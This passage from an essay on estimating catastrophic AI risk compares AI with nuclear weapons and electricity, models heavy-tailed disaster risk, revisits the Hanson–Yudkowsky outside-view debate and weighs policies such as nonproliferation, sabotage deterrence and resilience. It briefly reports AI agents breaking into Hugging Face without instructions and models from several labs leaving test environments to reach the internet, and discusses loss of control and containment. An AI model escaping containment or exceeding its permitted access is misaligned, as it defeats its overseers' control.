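| 10 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 53% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.09% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.32% | 0.003% | 99% |

For a disaster *k* times the minimum size, the heavier tail contributes *k*/9 times as much of the chance as the lighter one, so it accounts for more than half of the risk of any disaster over nine times the minimum. If the smallest disaster counted kills a million people, one 1,000 times as large kills a billion, and nearly all of the chance of that comes from the heavier-tailed class, which has a tenth of the weight.

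The low exponent has some historical support. Taleb (2016), in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*, estimates an exponent of around 0.5 for violent conflict over the past two thousand years. The exponent of 1.5 is only illustrative.

Refining the thinner tail barely changes the estimated risk. Raising its exponent from 1.5 to 2 would lower the chance of a disaster 1,000 times the minimum size by less than 1%. Doubling the weight on the heavier tail would almost double that chance, and raising the heavier tail's exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 would cut it to about a quarter.

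Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, proves more generally that in any such mixture, the lowest possible exponent eventually dominates the tail, however small its weight. The proof assumes that events can grow without limit, but deaths are limited by the world's population. If the minimum is a million deaths, an event that killed everyone alive would be only about 8,000 times as large. A class with a weight of one in 10,000 would still account for less than half of the risk at that size, so Taleb's result does not mean that every far-fetched class dominates the estimate.

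Uncertainty about the exponent, which sets how heavy the tail is, also raises the harm a forecaster should expect, even if the best guess about the exponent stays the same. With an exponent of 1.5, the average disaster is three times the minimum. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average is six times the minimum at 1.2 and 2.25 times at 1.8, or about 4.1 times overall.

### Where the weights come from

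Nobody has data for the weights, because there is no record of how often technologies that resembled both weapons and electricity turned out like weapons. The weights also depend on which classes the forecaster lists. In the first example, equal weights on nuclear weapons and electricity would give a total risk of 5.25%. Adding steam, railways and computing, with the same low risk as electricity and equal weights on all five, would lower the total to 2.4%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about AI.

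Still, a forecaster who refuses to set weights usually sets them implicitly. Someone who uses only the history of electricity gives it a weight of 100%, which is harder to defend than 80%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument by comparing AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to rely on rough and contested expert judgments because they have to make a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options.

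Rough weights can be enough for a decision. In the first example, any weight on the weapon-like class between 5% and 40% gives a total between about 1% and 4.3%. Someone who would support strict precautions at a risk of 1% only has to decide whether the weight is above about 5%.

Evidence can also change the weight given to each reference class. Makrehchi suggests five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies, including whether simple trends still predict its performance, whether systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it. The results so far are mixed. Progress has followed a visible trend, but the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude reportedly leads grew very quickly in 2026. These tests can show whether to raise or lower a weight, but not by how much.

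Data on past disasters could make the estimate more exact. With an exponent of 0.5, about 68% of disasters stay below ten times the minimum size, compared with about 97% with an exponent of 1.5. Suppose AI caused ten disasters and none exceeded ten times the minimum. Bayes' rule adjusts each class's weight according to how likely the evidence would be if that class were the right one. The weight on the heavier tail would fall from 10% to about 0.3%, and the chance that the next disaster exceeds 1,000 times the minimum would fall from 0.32% to about 0.014%. The heavier tail would still account for about three-quarters of that remaining chance. This method works only if small and large disasters arise in the same way, and an engineered pandemic might have no smaller predecessors.

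A quiet decade would be much weaker evidence. In the first example, it would lower the weight on the weapon-like class only from 20% to about 19.8%, because a decade would almost always be quiet even with a 10% risk spread over a century.

### When a small weight decides everything

Another objection is that the method gives too much influence to frightening stories. If most of the estimated risk comes from a small weight on an extreme class, anyone can change a decision by inventing a worse class. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify handing over the wallet.

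*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people's estimates of AI risk are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of about 2%.

The mixture also limits the effect of a far-fetched class. A class with a weight of 0.1% can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, even if catastrophe is certain within that class. Its effect on expected deaths can be larger, but the size of the human population limits that too. The promised reward in Pascal's mugging has no such limit. Ord and colleagues accept a similar limit when they say that some remaining doubt about an argument is tolerable if the risk it implies is small compared with the stakes.

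The forecaster also has to look for extreme harms from every option, because a method that looks for them on only one side of a decision will favor the other side. Slowing AI, for example, might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and that possibility needs a weight and a probability too.

The problem remains at moderate weights. Informed people disagree about whether the weapon-like class deserves a weight of 5% or 40%, and the choice changes the risk estimate about fourfold.

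### Splitting the risk by route

Much of the difficulty comes from using one reference class for everything AI might do. Makrehchi separates everyday uses of AI from extreme ones. A forecaster can split the risk further, by how the harm would happen, and choose a reference class for each pathway.

| Route | Example | Class that fits best | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A small group releases a pathogen designed with AI | Weapon-like for biology, software security for hacking | Many attackers with highly capable AI |
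| War | A country uses AI to disable a rival's forces | Nuclear weapons and industrialised wars | A war between countries with advanced AI |
| Accident | A hospital relies on a faulty system | General-purpose technologies, but nuclear false alarms for military systems | Thousands of workplaces depending on one model |
| Loss of control | A system evades its operators and nobody can stop it | None fits well | Any case on a catastrophic scale |
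| Slow social damage | Job losses and distrust weaken institutions | General-purpose technologies, especially the Industrial Revolution | A case severe enough to kill a tenth of humanity |

The history of electricity and factories is useful for estimating the risk of ordinary accidents and social damage from AI, but much less so for war and misuse of biology. Estimating these risks separately reduces the reference class problem, though it leaves fewer past cases to count for each one.

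Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% for misuse, 1% for war, 2% for loss of control, and 0.1% each for accidents and social damage. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.1%. They probably are not, since a war could push a government to release systems that its engineers do not trust. However the routes are linked, the total must lie between the largest single figure, 2%, and the sum, 4.2%.

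The figure for war should include only the risk that AI adds, or the forecaster will count wars that would have happened without it. The forecaster also has to count a war fought with an engineered pathogen under only one heading, and should leave some probability for routes that nobody has thought of.

The total still depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, the figure with the least evidence behind it. If that chance were 0.1% instead of 2%, the total would be about 2.3%, and if it were 10%, about 12%. Splitting the risk does not improve this estimate, but it can show two forecasters that they agree about accidents and war and differ only about loss of control. A single comparison with electricity or nuclear weapons would hide that.

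### The dispute over the outside view

All these methods assume that a forecaster can learn something about AI from past cases. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, have disagreed about this since at least 2005.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that no past situation was similar enough to AI to support an outside view of when it would arrive. He thought the method needed nearly interchangeable cases, and that people usually pick an analogy after deciding what they want it to prove. Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without being that close. He suggested collecting predictions of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented, and counting how many came true.

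Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had chosen this class with a fair idea of what it would show. He asked why Hanson had not used all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. The right class had been obvious, by contrast, in Kahneman's textbook project.

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) uses four past jumps in the rate of growth as a reference class: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another jump might be substantially overdue within a century, and that the world economy would then double every week to month. Early adopters had gained a smaller advantage over others with each jump, partly because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. He therefore expected "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

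In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson puts computers among the many innovations that did not change the underlying growth rate, and compares AI to those that did. His comparison implies faster change than the history of electricity does, but less danger from any one group than the nuclear comparison does.

Yudkowsky answered with the "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes to reach loose conclusions without dates or numbers, such as that AI able to improve itself will speed up progress. In *The Weak Inside View*, he complained that Hanson was simply extending the same graph. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he called the wider problem "reference class tennis". Each class proposed for AI assumed its own answer. One person had put belief in a technological singularity in the class of prophecies about a new world, good or evil, none of which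 had come true. Hanson put AI in the class of growth jumps. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the rise of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects little change will look foolish.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with experiments in which the outside view had worked well. Students who expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they had in the past. With hundreds of such cases, the next one resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble one another. He compared them to balls drawn from the same barrel. The 24 general-purpose technologies fit that comparison much less well. Wheat and nanotechnology differ from each other about as much as either differs from AI, so AI does not stand out from the list, but it is hard to believe that one process produced them all.

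Hanson denied that he was trying to end the argument. He wrote that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's reasoning and that his case rested on much more than one projection. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale, and he judged a forecaster's categories by whether they had already proved useful on related problems. "General-purpose technology" has proved useful for forecasting economic growth, but neither it nor "weapon-like technology" has proved useful for forecasting catastrophes.

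Yudkowsky is right that the experiments do not show that an outside view works for a single unprecedented case. But a plausible story about causes can be just as misleading, and a weak inside view gives no probability to someone who has to decide what to do. Hanson's own forecasts show the risk of relying on an outside view. In an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The median LEAP expert now expects it around 2050, if it comes this century.

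*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) recommends resolving the dispute with the mixture method, which uses several reference classes, weights each by its relevance, and then adjusts for what is known about the particular case. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and their own liking for Asian food, then change their choice after eating a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because "the" implies that there is only one reference class.

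Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, went further in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), which recommends dropping the phrase. He had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and he thought only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the other uses gained undeserved credibility from forecasting experiments that supported only reference classes. He also criticised people for averaging several methods with weights chosen by intuition. He said that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, did not advise this and that forecasting tournaments did not support it.

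A critical reviewer replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", and that asking what someone means would be enough. Kokotajlo called this more moderate proposal sensible but stood by his own. His complaint applies to the example above, where the 20% weight was not based on any data. A forecaster can still use the 2.4%, but it would be wrong to present it as a historical finding about AI.

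### Systems that act on their own

Nuclear weapons and electricity are tools that do nothing until somebody uses them, which may not be true of AI. One of Kokotajlo's sample sentences treats AI as either a technology or a new intelligent species, and a forecaster who takes the second idea seriously needs a third reference class. If that class gets 10% weight and a 30% chance of catastrophe, and the original weights are scaled down to fit, the total risk rises from 2.4% to about 5.2%. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without instructions, which is some reason to doubt that AI is only a tool. But people had built those agents, given them computers and set the test they were trying to pass, so the history of tools is still relevant to how much access people will give such systems and whether they will switch them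 off in time.

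## What each comparison implies for policy

Many people use the same historical comparison to estimate the risk from AI and to choose a policy for it. Those who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually propose controls like the ones governments placed on those weapons, while those who compare it to electricity propose ordinary regulation and stronger defences. Both groups assume that what worked for the older technology would also work for AI, which can be false even when the comparison gives an accurate estimate of the danger.

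### Controlling AI like nuclear material

Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan offered countries nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made a similar bargain legally binding, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries comply. This approach, called nonproliferation, aims to prevent harm by limiting a dangerous capability to a few actors.

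Several proposals for AI copy parts of this system. Altman and others want an expert agency that can carry out inspections. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a treaty that would allow only countries with good enough domestic regulation to own powerful chips. Hendrycks and others are more concerned with terrorists. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, divides their plan into three parts: tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and building safeguards into models so that they refuse to help with attacks.

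In September 2026, two experts questioned the nuclear model in an essay for Foreign Affairs, which Minval carried in Russian and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarised in Romanian. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade, and only nine have them today. But the two experts argue that the treaty and its inspectors deserve only part of the credit. They describe 14 governments outside the five recognised nuclear powers that considered or started a weapons programme:

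- South Korea, Taiwan and Libya gave up under pressure from the United States, joined in Libya's case by Britain.
- Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria.
- Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stopped mainly for domestic reasons, such as cost or a change of political system.
- India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb anyway.

The two experts also think luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. Policymakers who copied Cold War institutions for AI could not count on the same luck.

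A supporter of nonproliferation could fairly answer that nine nuclear-armed states are much better than 25, and that an imperfect system for AI might also be worth having. The objection that AI gives inspectors much less to control is harder to answer. Critics in AI Frontiers describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. In AI, advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them with machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, rival suppliers will probably emerge, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. The critics conclude that export controls give governments a period of time, and that governments have to decide how to use it.

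Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists the international coordination on some other technologies that people have compared to nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks led to United Nations reports affirming that the laws of war apply online and to confidence-building measures between states, but not to a treaty ending such attacks. Radio led to rules for sharing frequencies, overseen by the International Telecommunication Union. The cases are few, but they suggest that an agency with nuclear-style inspectors would be an unusual outcome.

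### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors separately propose that rival states deter each other through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to gaining a decisive lead through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would gamble on a sudden lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

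The threat of sabotage differs from the threat of nuclear retaliation in how much the target could lose. Suppose a state would gain *B* by winning the AI race and lose *C* if a rival sabotaged its project, which would succeed with probability *q*. The state will hold back only if *q* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *C*). In a nuclear war, an attacker could lose its cities. If that loss is 100 times the gain, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. A state whose AI project is sabotaged loses buildings, chips and time. If the gain is ten times that loss, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91% of the time to deter the state. Sabotage might succeed that often, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. But a government could lower the odds by hiding its work, spreading it over many sites or keeping copies of its models.

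The sabotaging state would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers argues that even the oldest, crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in world politics, while the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A nuclear test is clear evidence that a rival has a bomb, but no similar event would show that a rival's AI was about to become decisive. A state might therefore bomb a harmless project or wait too long.

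Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, doubts that the stability of the Cold War would carry over to AI. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because a player who cheats loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. Suppose each side gets 3 points a round when both hold back and 1 point when both race, and a side that races alone gets 5. Racing alone gains 2 points now but loses 2 points in every later round, so holding back is the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least one half. If the first state to reach superintelligence won permanently, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

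Kluth thinks the AI race is closer to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and both may die if neither swerves. He recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, where either could start a fire by accident even though neither would do so deliberately. This seems a serious problem for the sabotage proposal, because a strike on another nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war.

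### Resilience and ordinary regulation

Someone who regards AI as a general-purpose technology will usually want existing regulators to deal with each use. The critique in AI Frontiers suggests following the example of the American regulator of food and medicines, and of the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications. It argues that AI is one of many things that could help a country obtain weapons of mass destruction. More physicists with doctorates would also help, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. That argument is weaker because an AI model, unlike a physicist, can be copied many times and put to work the same day.

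Ordinary regulation has gaps for the most general systems. A drug regulator can check an AI system that recommends doses, but no sector's regulator was responsible for the agents that broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own tests. Attackers also ignore regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers need not wait for slow adoption, so they also recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, wherever they come from.

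In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast resilience with "extraordinary" government intervention. They identify three marks of it:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that might happen, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
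- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. An executive order banning the release of model weights, issued before anyone had used them in an attack, would have all three. A law requiring firms to screen orders for synthetic DNA would have at least the second, because those firms are not the attackers, yet Kapoor and Narayanan would probably welcome it, since they support better screening. The marks can help a government judge how much evidence it should need, but not whether a policy is wise.

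Kapoor and Narayanan say that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to get around. They expect controls on AI to erode constantly because, in their view, its core methods are well known, rival states can match the leading models within months, and anyone can download capable models or pay to use them over the internet. A government determined to stop AI from spreading would have to restrict downloadable models, license new ones and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. Governments had to build the nuclear system only once, but they would have to do something similar again for the next powerful digital technology.

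Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that governments have overreacted to new technologies before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. American officials restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. In contrast, they note that terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about much wider government surveillance, which society has largely accepted.

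To build resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and closer tracking of dangerous biological materials. These measures are harder to enact than an executive order, which the president can sign alone, because legislators must fund them and thousands of organisations must cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work and has not acted even where both sides agree, as on transparency, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. This weakens their case, because showing that controls would fail does not help if government is too slow to build defences.

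### Using the gap as preparation time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, starts from the same concern about erosion but finds more value in delay. She separates two goals that people tend to combine. A government may want to control the most advanced systems at any given time, which is realistic because they need enormous numbers of chips and the cost of the best models keeps rising. Or it may want to control a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, which becomes harder every year because the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

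If the cost of a capability starts at *C* and falls by a factor of *f* each year, a group with a budget of *b* can afford it after log(*C*/*b*)/log(*f*) years. For example, a hypothetical capability that costs $100 million at first and becomes ten times cheaper each year would be affordable to a group with $100,000 after three years. Export controls that doubled the group's costs would delay it by less than four months. A group that can download a finished model skips most of the wait.

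Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could track large stocks at first, but eventually anyone with enough land would come under suspicion, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks permanent nonproliferation for AI would be similarly intrusive and would not work.

Her alternative treats the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it, for example by training power grid operators, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the gap, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, and better testing to identify dangers earlier.

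The value of extra time depends on how close the defences are to being ready. In the earlier example, attackers get a hacking capability after six months and hospitals need three years to install a defence. Delaying the attackers by another six months shortens the hospitals' exposure from two and a half years to two years, while halving the installation time shortens it to one year. If a screening system for DNA orders needed only a year, the same six-month delay would remove the exposure. So delay seems most useful in biology, where fewer organisations have to act.

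Toner does not claim that this would be enough. Several new threats might arrive at once, or researchers might find a way to make already-public models much better at hacking. She says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation talk publicly about terrorists but are mainly worried about losing control of AI, and want a delay of a year or two.

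Her disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan is smaller than their titles and slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call chip export controls a modest intervention. The two sides differ mainly in how much they expect delay to help, and measuring how quickly open models catch up on dangerous tasks could settle part of that disagreement.

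### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract and was labeled a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many supporters of the nuclear comparison want governments to restrain AI companies, but in this case a government was trying to make a company drop its own restrictions.

The analyst Ben Thompson defended the government's position in his newsletter Stratechery, and Gruber (2026) quotes the central passage on his blog Daring Fireball. Thompson holds that international law ultimately depends on power, and that a few capabilities are strong enough to limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but cannot safely bomb North Korea. He argues that if AI becomes that powerful, a company that decides how the military may use it is building a rival centre of power. He adds that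 nobody has argued more loudly than Amodei that AI is heading that way. Thompson therefore thinks that either Anthropic accepts that Congress and the president will decide how its models are used, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, called this "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber read it as an argument against rule by corporations, since voters elect the people who set defence policy but not the heads of defence contractors. But he also complained that Congress was absent from the affair. Dwarkesh Patel replied by comparing AI to industrialisation.

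Thompson is right that people who use the nuclear comparison to demand extraordinary caution cannot expect the state to treat an AI company like a maker of office software. But the history of the bomb doesn't support his two options. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and it withdrew in 1946. The government owned the plant and the plutonium, and it hired General Electric to take over rather than destroying DuPont. Anthropic owns its models, so its refusal does deprive the state of something, but the state could still buy from a competitor, pay for its own model or ask Congress for a law. Thompson also concedes that current models do not yet rival the military, so his argument applies at most to the future.

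Rebecca Gibbons wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that the courts had since found the Pentagon's action unlawful. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the episode as a sign that the state's control over AI is already growing too strong. Gibbons instead concludes that a company can suffer for trying to reduce harm.

### Safeguards on people and on machines

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful because it shows the danger of relying on one person's judgment. An American president can order a launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company answers to investors and faces no comparable check when deciding whether to release a model. Gibbons wants regulation that applies to every company. Amodei asked for something similar in June 2026, when he called for the government to be able to stop the release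 of risky models. A company can accept this government power and still refuse to remove its own limits for a military customer.

Gibbons is more critical of the comparison on surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard warheads and try to ensure that as few people as possible can use them, while AI companies earn money by attracting as many users as possible. The July attack on Hugging Face convinced her that surety is much harder for AI, because an AI model, unlike a warhead, can try to escape. She recommends stricter standards for test environments, delays before the release of more capable models, and strict limits on AI that improves itself.

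These controls are demanding, even though Gibbons warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy. She objects to copying the race to build the bomb, but in some respects she wants AI companies to be as careful as the people who guard nuclear weapons. The two experts writing in Foreign Affairs are less optimistic that governments will act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The two experts think such incidents are too remote from most people's lives to produce lasting political pressure, and that it would be too dangerous to wait for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima.

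They also say that an international system cannot simply copy the nuclear one. In the nuclear policy podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent. This seems sensible, because inspectors from an international agency would need national rules to enforce. But one country's rules do little about a model released in another.

### The cost of being wrong

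A government that treats a general-purpose technology like a bomb may lose much of its benefit. In the 1990s, restrictions on encryption slowed the spread of a tool that ordinary people needed for security. With AI, the losses could include new medicines, research and competition between companies. Officials would also have less time for practical work. Critics in AI Frontiers make this complaint about the idea of an atomic agency for AI. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that the all-or-nothing picture of nuclear war distracts from slower damage to society.

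Nuclear history has an example of the opposite mistake. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. American officials could lift the export controls on encryption, but nobody could undo India's acquisition of the bomb. Similarly, a company cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them.

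Irreversibility is a reason for caution, but whether strict controls are worthwhile also depends on how well they work. Suppose weapon-like AI would have a 10% chance of killing 800 million people this century, an expected toll of 80 million, and strict controls would cause 5 million deaths by delaying new medicines. Controls that halved the risk would save 40 million lives in expectation if AI is weapon-like, so they would be worthwhile if the chance that it is weapon-like exceeded 12.5%. If the controls eroded so quickly that they cut the risk by only a twentieth, they would save at most 4 million lives in expectation and would not be worthwhile even if AI were certainly weapon-like.

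These numbers are invented, but they show why Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about erosion matters. Someone who is sure that AI is as dangerous as the bomb could still reject nuclear-style controls because they would fail, and someone who thinks the danger unlikely could support an effective control that imposes little burden. Failed controls can also make matters worse. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if a country relied mainly on nonproliferation and neglected its defences, one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could leave it badly exposed.

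Spending on resilience wastes less if the comparison turns out to be wrong. Suppose a programme of disease monitoring and vaccine research cost the equivalent of 500,000 lives and cut the risk from weapon-like AI by a tenth. It would be worthwhile if the chance that AI is weapon-like exceeded about 6%. If it also prevented 500,000 deaths from natural outbreaks, that benefit alone would equal its cost, even if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen.

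### Measures worth taking under either comparison

The table lists the main proposals and what each could achieve if AI resembles nuclear weapons or if it resembles electricity.

| Measure | If AI is like nuclear weapons | If AI is like electricity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Blocks one step of a biological attack | Also stops attackers who do not use AI | Needs nearly every supplier to take part |
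| Disease monitoring and faster vaccines | Limits deaths from an engineered pandemic | Helps against natural outbreaks | Expensive and slow to build |
| Security testing for hospitals and power grids | Reduces damage from cyberweapons | Reduces ordinary crime | Thousands of organisations must act |
| Outside tests and early access for defenders before release | Gives warning and time to prepare | Finds faults in ordinary products | May buy only months |
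| Strict containment of AI during tests | Makes an escape less likely | Protects other companies from break-ins | Outsiders cannot easily check it |
| Export controls on advanced chips | Limit who can train the largest models | Reduce trade and competition | Do little about models already available |
| Permanent licensing and a ban on open models | Keeps some capabilities from attackers for a time | Slows research and gives officials great power | Erodes as costs fall |
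| Sabotage of rival projects | Might prevent a decisive lead | Risks war over an ordinary technology | No clear sign of when to act |

The first five measures are worth taking on either view, though a government that thinks AI is like electricity would spend less on them. Outside tests and containment also address loss of control, unlike resilience against terrorists. Chip controls are more debatable, but a government can lift them later, and they suit the goal Toner considers realistic, limiting who can build the most advanced systems. Permanent licensing should depend on evidence that it would keep dangerous capabilities from attackers for longer than defenders need to prepare. Sabotage is the hardest to justify under uncertainty, because a state that misjudges its rival's project could cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent.
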